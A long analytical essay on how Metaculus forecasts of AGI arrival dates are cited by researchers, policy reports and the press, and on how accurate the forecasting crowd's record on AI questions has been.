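Some analysts use the forecast as an input to a formula. In a review of AI timelines, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combined several judgement-based forecasts and gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23. In a weighted average of probabilities, a ten-point rise in the Metaculus forecast would raise the result by 2.3 points. Epoch gave more weight than this to Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with an excellent record, and less to AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers.

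Economists have also cited the Metaculus forecast. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated), a paper on growth and existential risk, lists expected arrival dates for transformative AI ranging from 2027, in two scenarios by AI forecasters, to 2047, in the survey by Grace and colleagues. It gives the Metaculus median as 2032, as of April 2026.

The paper defines transformative AI as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, which it acknowledges is a somewhat higher bar than AGI. The Metaculus date comes from a question about a Turing test, a model car, multiple-choice exams and programming problems. An economist who used 2032 as the start of full automation would be relying on a test that a machine could pass while still unable to do most jobs.

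Using only the median causes a separate problem. Suppose someone is considering a project in October 2026 that will pay off in ten years, but only if AGI has not arrived by then. The general AI median that month was November 2030, so a model that treated the median as the arrival date would value the project at nothing. Under the full forecast, the project had a 25% chance of paying off because AGI had a 25% chance of arriving after October 2036. A large enough payoff could justify the cost.

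### Choosing between experts

80,000 Hours began its review by regretting that no group of experts could tell the public when to expect AGI. Leaders of AI companies gave a 25% chance by 2026, but they have an interest in optimism. Published AI researchers gave a 25% chance by about 2032, but their earlier forecasts had been too slow, and doing research is a different skill from predicting where a field will go. 80,000 Hours therefore turned to people who are good at forecasting.

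The two groups of forecasters disagreed more than the two expert groups, whose dates were about six years apart. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, while superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave the same chance by 2047. Part of this twenty-year gap is because the tournament took place before ChatGPT was released. Wording may also explain part of it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that the tournament's criteria differed from those of both Metaculus questions, although 80,000 Hours treated the two groups as answering the same question.

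80,000 Hours gave some weight to every group but treated none as decisive. It also thought the Metaculus definition was too strict because it requires robotics, and too lax because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. The forecast played a fairly small part in the argument, helping to show that AGI before 2030 was within the range of informed opinion. The review said that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

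### Reasons to hurry

80,000 Hours still thought readers should take the possibility seriously. It argued that if 30% of experts said your plane was going to explode and 70% said it wouldn't, you shouldn't treat the lack of consensus as a reason to do nothing. Roser made a similar point about public debate, which he thought had not caught up with how soon AI might transform the world.

An argument of this kind doesn't depend on an exact date. Suppose that preparing for early AGI costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* if AGI did come early. Preparing is worth the cost if the probability of early AGI exceeds *C*/*L*. If the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5%, so preparing is worthwhile whether the crowd gives early AGI a 25% or a 40% chance.

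A career decision can be more sensitive to changes in the forecast. A student might not want to be overtaken by AGI during a five-year PhD. For someone starting in October 2025, that month's forecast gave about a 36% chance of general AI before graduation, assuming probability is spread evenly between the published points. For someone starting a year later, the figure was about 54%. A student who would skip the PhD if the chance were above 50% would have enrolled in the first year but not the second. For this student, it matters which month's forecast an advice page quotes, and whether an AI passing the Metaculus tests would really make a PhD pointless.

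Sarma and colleagues warn policymakers against optimising for a single date. They recommend that governments prepare for a range of scenarios, including very early ones, and agree in advance on what would make them reconsider. Their suggested triggers include AI that can complete several-week software projects without help and the automation of more than half of AI research. A government that followed this advice would need the Metaculus forecast mainly as evidence that early scenarios deserve a plan.

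### From the question page to the press

Metaculus publishes the median forecast with the number of forecasters and a range covering the middle half of the probability, and it lists the resolution criteria on the question's page. In June 2026, the median date for general AI was February 2033, with a range of March 2029 to June 2041.

TechBullion, a technology and finance site, had reported a very similar forecast in April, attributing to nearly 2,000 contributors a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. These details are accurate, but the article doesn't specify the forecast question, so a reader wouldn't know that it requires a robot to build a model car. It dates the figure only to "early 2026" and omits the upper end of the range. Someone who sees only the 25% and 50% dates might think AGI by 2040 was close to certain, when the crowd put more than a quarter of its probability after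 2040.

The larger change is that TechBullion attributes the forecast to experts. It opens with a fall in the "median expert estimate" to 2033 and closes by saying that the expert community is updating faster than ever, though in between it correctly describes Metaculus as a platform that aggregates its contributors' predictions. The article also gives 2040 as the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who are experts, when the figure was 2047.

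More careful sources can misdescribe a forecast too. 80,000 Hours captioned its graph with the claim that the "mean estimate" on Metaculus had fallen from 50 years to five in four years. The forecast is a median, which can differ from the mean by several years. A general AI forecast from around the end of 2024 had a median of November 2031, with a quarter of its probability after April 2042. If the average date in that last quarter was 2060, the mean of the whole forecast was about 2038.

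Sarma and colleagues cite this review in their RAND report. In a footnote, they write that forecasts on both AGI questions shifted from 50 years away to five. They probably took this from the review's caption, which described only one of the questions. Their main text gives different figures, with a median of about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, which was then seven years away. Language models drafted most of the report, and people checked and revised it, so readers can't tell from the text whether a model or a person introduced the discrepancy.

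The report also discusses Metaculus together with prediction markets, although two of the weaknesses it lists, tied-up capital and manipulation by wealthy traders, apply only to the markets. Metaculus itself firmly distinguishes its platform from prediction markets.

### Headlines

The World Economic Forum, a much more prominent publisher than TechBullion, published a careful article by Roser. He told readers that Metaculus forecasters "are not experts in AI" but people who work hard at making good forecasts, and he warned that his sources defined the technology in very different ways. The Forum nevertheless presented the article in its headline as showing how experts see AI developing. The main chart covers 1,128 people: 812 AI experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters (more than a quarter of the total) and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated a date from trends in computing power. The Metaculus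 date was also soon outdated, since the median for general AI had moved from 2040 to about 2033 by late March 2023.

The Decoder ran a headline about human-like AI by 2026, but the date came from the weak AGI question. The article explained that there were two questions, one of them about a weaker form of general AI. A reader who remembered only the headline would have expected human-like AI by 2026, which the forecasters had never predicted.

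ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (March 2026) states in its headline that Stanford researchers believe AGI is only three years away. Its summary table puts the Metaculus date for strong AGI at about November 2033, more than seven years after publication. The table contains no three-year estimate from a Stanford researcher. The closest entry is three to five years, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Unlike most retellings, the article mentions that the Metaculus date had recently moved later.

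### Are they experts?

*When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* told readers that experts, on the whole, thought human-level AI was likely to arrive in their lifetime, and it listed Metaculus among the evidence. In 2025 a critic disputed the word "expert", replying in *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* that anybody can forecast on the site.

The authors agreed that calling these expert predictions would be wrong, and promised to make that clearer. They wanted to keep Metaculus on the list because, they said, its track record compares well with those of many AI experts and superforecasters, and they proposed a footnote to explain this. The critic answered that a footnote wasn't enough, because the article's main text would mislead anyone who didn't already know Metaculus.

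Roser's article contains a good argument for consulting people outside a field. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later. Forecasting skill is also a kind of expertise, and a list of experts limited to AI researchers would leave it out. But someone who reads "experts think" in an article about AI will assume that the experts know about AI. "Metaculus forecasters think" is about as short and avoids this problem.

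The same article also names both Metaculus questions and dates its figures to July 2025, which several later citations do not.

| Source | Date of the figure | Metaculus median | Question | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* | 31 Oct 2022 | 2028 and 2040 | Weak and general AI, both labelled | Comparison with superforecasters |
| Roser | Nov 2022 | 2040 | General AI | Shift in opinion, urgency |
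| 80,000 Hours | Dec 2024 | 2031 | General AI | One of five groups, career advice |
| *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* | Jul 2025 | 2027 and 2033 | Weak and general AI, both named | Evidence of expert opinion |
| Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | about 2033 | Apparently general AI | One of several methods, policy planning |
| ABC Money | Not given, published Mar 2026 | about Nov 2033 | "Strong AGI" | Background to a bolder headline |
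| TechBullion | Early 2026 | 2033 | Apparently general AI | Main evidence that experts have changed their minds |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Apr 2026 | 2032 | Apparently general AI | A date for transformative AI |

### Rough numbers and exact digits

The best argument for quoting the forecast is that it gives critics a published date and written criteria to examine, when people would otherwise just say AGI is coming "soon" or is "decades away". Aguirre's Unconcerned Expert, who would only say that a catastrophe wasn't very likely, could never be shown to be wrong. 80,000 Hours could object to the robotics requirement because Metaculus had written it down, while the company leaders in the same review had not clearly defined what they were predicting.

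A rough number can also be useful to people who don't defer to it. They can treat it as an average of what a fairly well-informed group thinks, watch how it changes, and ask themselves why their own estimate differs.

One objection to citing the forecasts as evidence is that exact figures make a forecast look better founded than it is. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus gave 3 September 2027 as the median date for weak AGI, although the middle half of the probability covered more than three years. The site's forecasts about the world after AGI look even more exact. On the Metaculus question list of July 2026, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI, based on answers from only 35 people, was 7.41% a year, with a middle half from 3.38% to 11.6%.

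A rough calculation shows that the last digit means little. Suppose the 35 forecasters' own medians are spread only half as widely as that range, so that their middle half covers about 4.1 percentage points. If the medians are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 3 points. The sampling error of the crowd's median is then about 1.25 × 3/√35, or 0.6 points, about sixty times one unit in the last digit shown. The real error is probably larger, because this calculation treats the forecasts as independent and equally weighted and ignores any error they share.

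On the page presenting its forecasts, Metaculus says it doesn't "claim to be an oracle", but calls itself one of the few well-calibrated tools for anticipating the future. Its evidence includes the 2022 US midterm elections, the early months of Covid-19 and a yearly forecasting contest in which the community forecast beat at least 97% of entrants two years running, all of which involved questions that resolved fairly quickly. Yet the example of a valuable forecast near the top of the page is the one for AGI, illustrated with news articles that cite it. Those citations show that people find the forecast useful or convenient, but a journalist citing it because it was easy to find doesn't make it more accurate. The page ends by inviting organisations to look at the company's business services, so Metaculus has a commercial reason to welcome the attention.

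Some users of the forecasts do warn their readers. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* arranges medians from Metaculus and Manifold into a calendar of coming events. It says that its forecasts have limited precision and that nobody should take the specific months or years as definitive. The warning helps, but the calendar still assigns each event a date.

A writer could cite the forecast more fully by saying that on 26 October 2026, Metaculus users gave a median date of November 2030 for a "general AI" that can pass exams, write code and assemble a model car, with a 50% chance that it would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036. That is too long for a headline, but it would fit in any of the articles and reports in the table.

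## How accurate the forecasts on AI have been

Metaculus has a good forecasting record across all subjects, and people who take its date for AGI seriously often cite that record as a reason to believe the date. In spring 2023 the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.127 on binary questions, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. But only 64 of the 1,735 questions behind that score concerned AI, and the community did much worse on those. Even a good record on AI questions might not mean the AGI date is accurate, because those questions were very different from the question of when AGI will arrive.

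### The first results

In December 2018 Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that measures progress in AI, began a year-long forecasting tournament. The organisers held structured interviews to find 100 questions whose answers policymakers would value, and forecasters and researchers entered 2,700 predictions. Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus presented the results at a workshop in 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that the community's average Brier score was 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would earn that score by giving every event a probability of 82% or 18%.

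This is the best reported score for the community on a set of AI questions, but also the least informative. Many of the 100 questions were still open, and the workshop summary gives no count of the rest. When a question resolves within a year of opening, its answer is often nearly clear from the start. The crowd was also small, with an average of 27 predictions per question.

The forecaster Charles Dillon did a more thorough analysis in July 2021. He collected 259 AI questions and took the community forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious. On the 41 binary questions he used, the Brier score was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

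The crowd's forecasts were still too high overall. They implied that about 17.5 of the 41 developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been only 2.5%. This bias is hard to see in the Brier score because it is easier to score well on events that seldom happen. Suppose a crowd gives all 41 questions a 43% chance. Its expected score is 0.245, but if only 11 events happen, it gets a better score of 0.222 even though its forecasts were much too high.

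Dillon treated this as weak evidence that the crowd expected AI to progress too fast. The questions weren't independent, since one slow year for AI would make many of them resolve No. Some also resolved No for reasons other than slow technical progress. In one case it looked as if nobody had tried to beat the record, and in another a system met the technical requirements but its developers hadn't submitted it to a journal. The weak AGI question could stay open for the same reasons.

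The forecasts on his 16 numeric questions showed no lean towards fast or slow progress, with eight answers on each side, but they were overconfident. The middle half of a calibrated forecast should contain the answer about half the time, so about eight of the 16 answers should have fallen inside it. Only two did, and both were counts of research papers, which are easy to extrapolate. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do this badly about 0.2% of the time. One of the forecasts missed because bitcoin miners had driven up the price of graphics chips.

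### The "near chance" dispute

In March 2023 Vasco Grilo, an outside analyst, compared the community's record on AI with its record on other subjects. On the site's track record page, the community's Brier score was 0.126 for all binary questions and 0.237 for those in the category "artificial intelligence". He concluded that on AI the community did little better than random, since forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25. Forecasting 36.5% on every question in the category, the rate at which they resolved Yes, would have scored slightly better than the community, at 0.232.

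AI was not the only subject that was hard to forecast. Grilo's scores for the site's categories ranged from about 0.04 for the easiest subjects to 0.30 or more for the hardest. This spread is a good reason to ignore the site-wide average when judging a forecast about AI. Some of the category scores also mean little, because many categories had only a handful of resolved questions.

Three members of Metaculus's staff objected later that year that 0.237 came from "only a small subset" of the site's AI questions. They combined four overlapping categories and found 64 resolved binary questions, on which 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts. The community's score on these was 0.207. The Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that favoured users with better records, scored 0.182.

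The category Grilo used contained about 46 of the 64 questions, so the community must have scored roughly 0.13 on the other 18 to bring the average down to 0.207. Nothing about those 18 makes them a better guide to AGI, but the full set is still fairer to use because it doesn't depend on how an administrator labeled the questions.

A commenter asked for the data and analysis so that others could reproduce them, noting "an obvious conflict of interest". The staff were judging their own platform, which sells forecasting services. A staff member replied that anyone could download the forecasts through the site's data interface, and offered to share the code, which was part of a larger and messier project. The score is probably right, because Grilo had already got 0.210 in April for a slightly different group of AI categories. The conflict of interest matters more for how the staff interpreted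 the score.

### How a good forecaster can score 0.207

A Brier score depends on how uncertain the questions are as well as on how good the forecaster is. Suppose an event has probability *p*, and a forecaster knows this and says so. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The best expected Brier score a forecaster can achieve on a fair coin flip is 0.25. For an event with a 90% chance, it is 0.09. It is higher, and so worse, than 0.207 whenever the event's probability is between about 29% and 71%. A perfectly calibrated crowd could therefore score 0.207 on AI questions because many of them are close to even odds, as Metaculus staff suspected.

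To see how much luck could matter, the staff treated the average community forecast on each of the 64 questions as the true probability and simulated the outcomes many times. Even though these forecasts were perfectly calibrated in the simulations, they scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of them. The staff concluded that the data couldn't rule out perfect calibration, so nobody could say the community was near chance.

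The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because a failure to reject calibration is not evidence of knowledge. A forecaster who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but does no better than chance.

A better defence of the crowd is to compare its score with what uninformed forecasts would have scored. Suppose every forecast had been either 29% or 71%, and each event had a 50% chance of happening regardless of the forecast. The expected score would be 0.294, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, since lower is better. With 64 independent questions the standard error is about 0.026, so the crowd's 0.207 is more than three standard errors better than the uninformed score. The real forecasts varied, so the comparison is approximate, but the crowd clearly knew something about AI.

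It is less clear that the crowd knew enough to be useful. For a calibrated crowd making the same forecasts, the standard error is about 0.024, which gives a 95% range around the observed score of 0.16 to 0.25, and forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25. Forecast errors on AI questions also tend to be correlated, so the real range is wider, and it easily includes both 0.237 and the Metaculus Prediction's score of 0.182. Much of the dispute was about differences too small to settle with 64 questions.

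A score of 0.207 can also sound good or bad depending on how it is described. A crowd would get that score by giving the actual outcome 54.5% on every question, which sounds barely better than guessing. A calibrated crowd would get the same score by always forecasting 71% or 29%, which sounds fairly well informed.

The difficulty of AI questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap in accuracy between AI and other subjects. The Metaculus Prediction combined the same users' forecasts on the same questions and scored 0.025 better than the community median, so those forecasts contained information that the median didn't capture. Metaculus has since retired the Metaculus Prediction. The loss in accuracy was tiny across all subjects, but on binary AI questions the retired aggregate may have been more accurate than the median by a useful margin.

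Nobody could have known in advance that 36.5% of the questions would resolve Yes. Grilo also compared the crowd with a formula based on how often earlier questions in the same categories had resolved Yes. The crowd did better on AI questions, scoring 0.210 against the formula's 0.248.

### Numbers and dates

The answers to the AGI questions are dates, so the community's record on questions about numbers and dates is more relevant than its record on yes-or-no questions. The staff found 88 resolved questions of this type about AI, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users. They rescaled each question's range to 0 to 1 and scored the forecasts with the CRPS, which adds up the errors over the whole range. The community scored 0.096, while a flat forecast, which treats every value in the range as equally likely, scored 0.172. When the staff resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter,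 the community did as badly as the flat forecast in less than 0.1% of the resamples.

A forecaster would score 0.096 by naming a single value and missing by just under a tenth of the range, which is nearly ten years on a question covering a century.

The flat forecast is easy to beat if the range is far wider than anyone finds plausible. Its score gives some idea of whether the ranges were that wide. A flat forecast scores 0.083 when the answer falls in the exact middle of the range and 0.333 when it falls at either end. If the answers are spread evenly over the range, the average is 0.167, close to the 0.172 in this sample. The answers evidently didn't all bunch in the middle, so the crowd had to do more than rule out implausible extremes to beat the flat forecast.

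On these questions the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.103, slightly worse than the community. One of the reply's authors explained in the comments that the community's worst forecasts on AI numbers had been overconfident, and that extremising made them more overconfident. This agrees with Dillon's finding two years earlier. For AGI dates, at least, the community forecast that readers see is probably no less accurate than the Metaculus Prediction.

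The staff's sample mixed many kinds of question. A separate tournament allows a closer look at which ones the crowd got wrong. Open Philanthropy, which has also funded Metaculus, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress in 2019 and offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. They fell into four groups:

- performance on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems
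- computing power, such as the speed of the best graphics chips for their price
- the number of research papers posted in various subfields
- economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where the actual values fell within the forecasts. The forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress over all 69 questions, but they were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and papers. They were also slightly too high for the economic indicators, though chance could explain this.

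Prieto noted that AI might therefore have been improving faster on tests than outside them, but he doubted that some of the measures were relevant. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of those machines had no graphics chips. Counts of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT was released or very soon after.

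The crowd's accuracy on AI was poor. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed to new forecasts, using a log score on which a flat forecast earns 0 and higher is better. The prediction averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of the same type on the site, and beat the flat forecast about 70% of the time. He concluded that it "narrowly beats chance". Its errors were often large. When a forecast was too high, the actual value was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median.

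A Metaculus employee objected that comparing scores at closing time puts the tournament at a disadvantage, because many of these questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. The employee also argued that the 70% figure is misleading. A perfect forecast for the total of two dice gives low probabilities to 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, which come up on a third of rolls, so it beats a flat forecast only two-thirds of the time. Both objections are sound, but neither changes the average of 0.70, and the dice example doesn't explain why answers repeatedly fell far out in the tail.

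Prize money and larger crowds didn't obviously improve accuracy. In an earlier series from late 2019 and early 2020, leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists averaged a score of 1.77 on 11 resolved numeric questions, though that is too few to show much. Within the tournament, accuracy didn't improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. Prieto thought that adding more people might no longer help at that size.

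These studies don't yield a simple correction for the AGI date. The forecasters in Dillon's study expected too many developments, while those in Prieto's underestimated benchmark results. The general AI question includes two benchmarks, which would suggest moving its date earlier, and a robot that somebody has to build and demonstrate, which would suggest moving it later.

### How other forecasters did

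None of these studies goes beyond 2023, and nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of Metaculus's AI questions since. This is a serious gap because the AI systems people now forecast are very different from those of 2021. Other forecasters' scores can show how difficult the period was to forecast, but not how well Metaculus did.

One survey asked people to forecast how high AI systems would score on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The clear failure was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

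Another group's forecasts for the same mathematics problems were much less accurate. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's other forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel therefore expected a lower score by December 2026 than the survey had correctly forecast for December 2025. Both groups had followed AI closely enough to be asked, so interest in the subject doesn't guarantee similar or accurate forecasts.

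Todd scored how well superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, AI company leaders and he himself had predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He doesn't name Metaculus as one of the groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Researchers did somewhat better overall but were far off on mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate the proof.

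The company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd thinks a reader who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have been about right. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on growth or employment.

Todd blames his own errors partly on a misunderstanding of how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a test score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects a score of 10% to reach only 12% in the same time will guess far too low. Todd also didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast a rate between that and the older trend.

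Metaculus users may well have made the same mistakes as the panel, since their benchmark forecasts in Open Philanthropy's tournament were also too low. But the survey respondents could have made these mistakes too and mostly didn't, so it would be unfair to assume that Metaculus did as badly as the panel.

Few analyses compare Metaculus directly with other platforms. One on the Metaculus site compared the community forecast with Manifold's prices on the same questions, which weren't limited to AI. It found the community more accurate on average, using Brier scores averaged over time. Open Philanthropy's questions also ran on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, so a comparison on AI alone was possible, but Prieto looked only at Metaculus.

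### From resolved questions to AGI

The crowd's record on AI, however good, covers questions other than when AGI will arrive. AGI hasn't arrived, so no forecast of its date has been proved right, and the only ones proved wrong are those whose dates have passed. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters may be well calibrated on whether a system will score above 90% on a particular test by next year but badly calibrated on when machines will match people in general ability. As evidence that the skill may not transfer, they cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed about AI after months of discussion.

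The value of a short-range record depends on how often crowds with good records turn out to be bad at long-range forecasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of crowds that can be trusted on AGI would have a good short-range record, and so would 60% of crowds that can't. Someone who began with 50% trust in a crowd should raise it to only 60% on seeing a good record. If only 10% of untrustworthy crowds had good records, trust would rise to 90%. Nobody knows the true percentages, because measuring them would require many resolved long-range questions.

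Metaculus has very few of those. The table gives the Brier scores that Grilo took from the site in 2023 for community forecasts made at various times before the answer was known, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Time before resolution | All subjects | AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
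| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | none |

On the 13 AI questions forecast a year ahead, the forecasts were no better than saying 50%. In October 2026 the median date for weak AGI was about ten months away, so these questions are the closest thing to a test of that forecast. The median for general AI was four years away, and only one AI question had been forecast even three years ahead. The poor five-year score for all subjects comes from only eight questions. Each row also contains different questions, so part of the decline may come from harder questions staying open longer. Prieto found no loss of accuracy between questions with less than a year to run and those with about two years.

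Questions that have already resolved are also a biased sample. If the crowd correctly gives each of 100 developments a 10% chance per year, about 19 of them will have happened after two years. The crowd's forecast for each development reaches 25% only after 2.7 years, so all 19 will have happened before that date, and someone who looks only at resolved questions will conclude that the crowd expected progress to be much slower than it was.

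Seven of Dillon's 41 date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median date. When he included the open questions, he found 11 developments that the crowd had given at least a 25% chance of happening by then. Its forecasts implied that between six and nine of them should have happened, but only four had. The crowd's forecasts therefore look too late if only resolved questions are counted, and too early if open ones are included.

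Administrators can add to the bias by failing to resolve questions on time. The person who had written many of the AI questions told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but he still hadn't eighteen months later. Those questions were missing from every score, and no one knows whether including them would have made the scores better or worse.

A good record on AI questions also covers many subjects that have little to do with AGI, because the staff's AI categories included funding for laboratories, export bans, new laws and the popularity of research fields. The staff argued that someone who is wrong about access to hardware will probably be wrong about AGI too, but they accepted that good forecasts on such subjects might not be enough. They also said that deciding which questions to count was an open problem.

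A benchmark score is only loosely related to general ability. The Hendrycks dataset was meant to be a lasting test of expert knowledge. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and after that the leading models scored too close together for the test to distinguish them. Researchers also found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. Even a crowd that forecast all these scores perfectly would not have known from them when AI could do most jobs. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%.

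Unlike most forecasts, forecasts of AGI may also affect the outcome they predict. Forecasts of an early arrival attract money and talent, and forecasts of a late one can deter them. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving, but the semiconductor industry treated it as a schedule to keep up with, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. Metaculus forecasts of next month's inflation hardly influence inflation, so a record on such questions can't show how well a crowd predicts events that its forecasts might affect.

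### What older predictions show

People have been predicting human-level AI for decades, and their record is another reason to doubt AI forecasts. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 such predictions in work that Sarma and colleagues cite. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts' predictions and to earlier ones that had already failed. Many put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

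The failure of older AI predictions is stronger evidence about AI forecasting in general than about Metaculus. Most of those predictions were informal remarks about a vaguely defined goal, and no one kept track of them. Metaculus has written criteria, combines many forecasts and scores them, which removes several likely causes of failure. Its median date for weak AGI also hasn't stayed 15 to 25 years away, as the older predictions often did.

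But better rules for combining and scoring forecasts can't fix the other cause of failure. Forecasters get better by making predictions and learning how they turned out, and on this subject they have had no outcomes to learn from. Sarma and colleagues also see no empirical basis for deciding whether an AI researcher's knowledge of the field or a superforecaster's general skill should count for more.

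### Is a poor record better than none?

People who have to plan for AGI need some source of forecasts, and most alternatives to Metaculus have no track record. The Metaculus crowd has beaten a flat forecast on 88 questions about AI, which shows that it has at least some knowledge of the subject. Its mistakes are also public, so Dillon, Grilo and Prieto could find them.

The reply is sound, but having a record doesn't by itself make the Metaculus forecast better than every rival. The superforecasters had the best general record of any group that Todd scored, but their AI forecasts were further off than those of the company leaders, who had no such record and had good reasons to exaggerate. On AI, a forecaster's general record has been a poor way to choose between sources. Readers may also see the 0.127 for all subjects and wrongly assume that it applies to AI.

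Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift in forecasts towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how often they have been right.

Dillon found that the middle half of the crowd's forecasts contained the answer to only two of 16 questions, when good calibration would predict eight. Prieto also found that the crowd tended to miss by a wide margin. In October 2026, the middle half of the general AI forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The crowd's record is a reason to put less than half of the probability between those dates, and more than the crowd does on both earlier and later ones.

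## Who the forecasters are and how other groups differ

The crowd's record on AI is too limited to show that its date for AGI is right, so people who trust the date also appeal to the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's combined estimate to be more accurate than most of its members' estimates. This depends on the members' errors being at least partly independent, so that one person's mistake can offset another's. Metaculus users are varied, but many probably read the same blogs, worry about the same risks and, lately, consult the same AI models.

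### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040. Every forecaster has read the same excited articles, which make the average forecast six years too early. Each forecaster also makes an individual error with a standard deviation of 15 years. One person's forecast then typically misses by √(6² + 15²), or 16.2 years. The average of a hundred forecasts misses by √(6² + 15²/100), or 6.2 years, and the average of ten thousand misses by 6.0. Averaging a hundred forecasts therefore removes nearly all the effect of individual errors but does not reduce the shared six-year error.

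Readers can't detect the errors that Metaculus users share by looking at how much the users disagree. That disagreement comes only from their individual errors, so a crowd can agree closely on a date that is badly wrong.

Correlation gives another way to measure the problem. If each pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, then *n* forecasters are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Recency weighting already reduces the 1,900 people on the general AI question to an effective sample of about 170. With a correlation of 0.2, those 170 are worth 4.9 independent forecasters, and four times as many would be worth 4.97. Nobody knows the true correlation for AGI forecasts, but who takes part clearly matters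 more than how many do.

### Who takes part

There is very little public information about Metaculus users. A staff member who posts as christian invited people to take the company's first user survey in nearly three years and promised to share what the company learned. Metaculus doesn't appear to have published the results.

Many of Metaculus's announcements appear on the EA Forum, which suggests that the site looks for people there. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often rank AI among the greatest dangers. Posts there about Metaculus cover new features, prize tournaments and job adverts, one of which Aguirre posted himself in 2020. Some of the tournaments suit that audience especially well, such as those on alternative proteins and on the work of GiveWell, which recommends charities. Metaculus also hosts questions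 that are probably of little interest outside the movement. In one, *How many of the top 50 Effective Altruism Forum users by karma*, 13 people have predicted how many of the forum's leading users in 2021 will still be active in 2026.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in the same circles, runs a yearly prediction contest with Metaculus. One reader, commenting on the 2026 contest, complained that Metaculus was "pretty unexciting to browse" compared with the betting sites Polymarket and Manifold. People who want excitement or money can go elsewhere, so those who stay on Metaculus probably enjoy careful forecasting for its own sake.

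Metaculus also recruits outside effective altruism. It has run contests with the hedge fund Bridgewater and produced flu forecasts in support of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A list of posts on an effective altruism site overstates that movement's share of the users, and it can't show how many forecasters came from the site.

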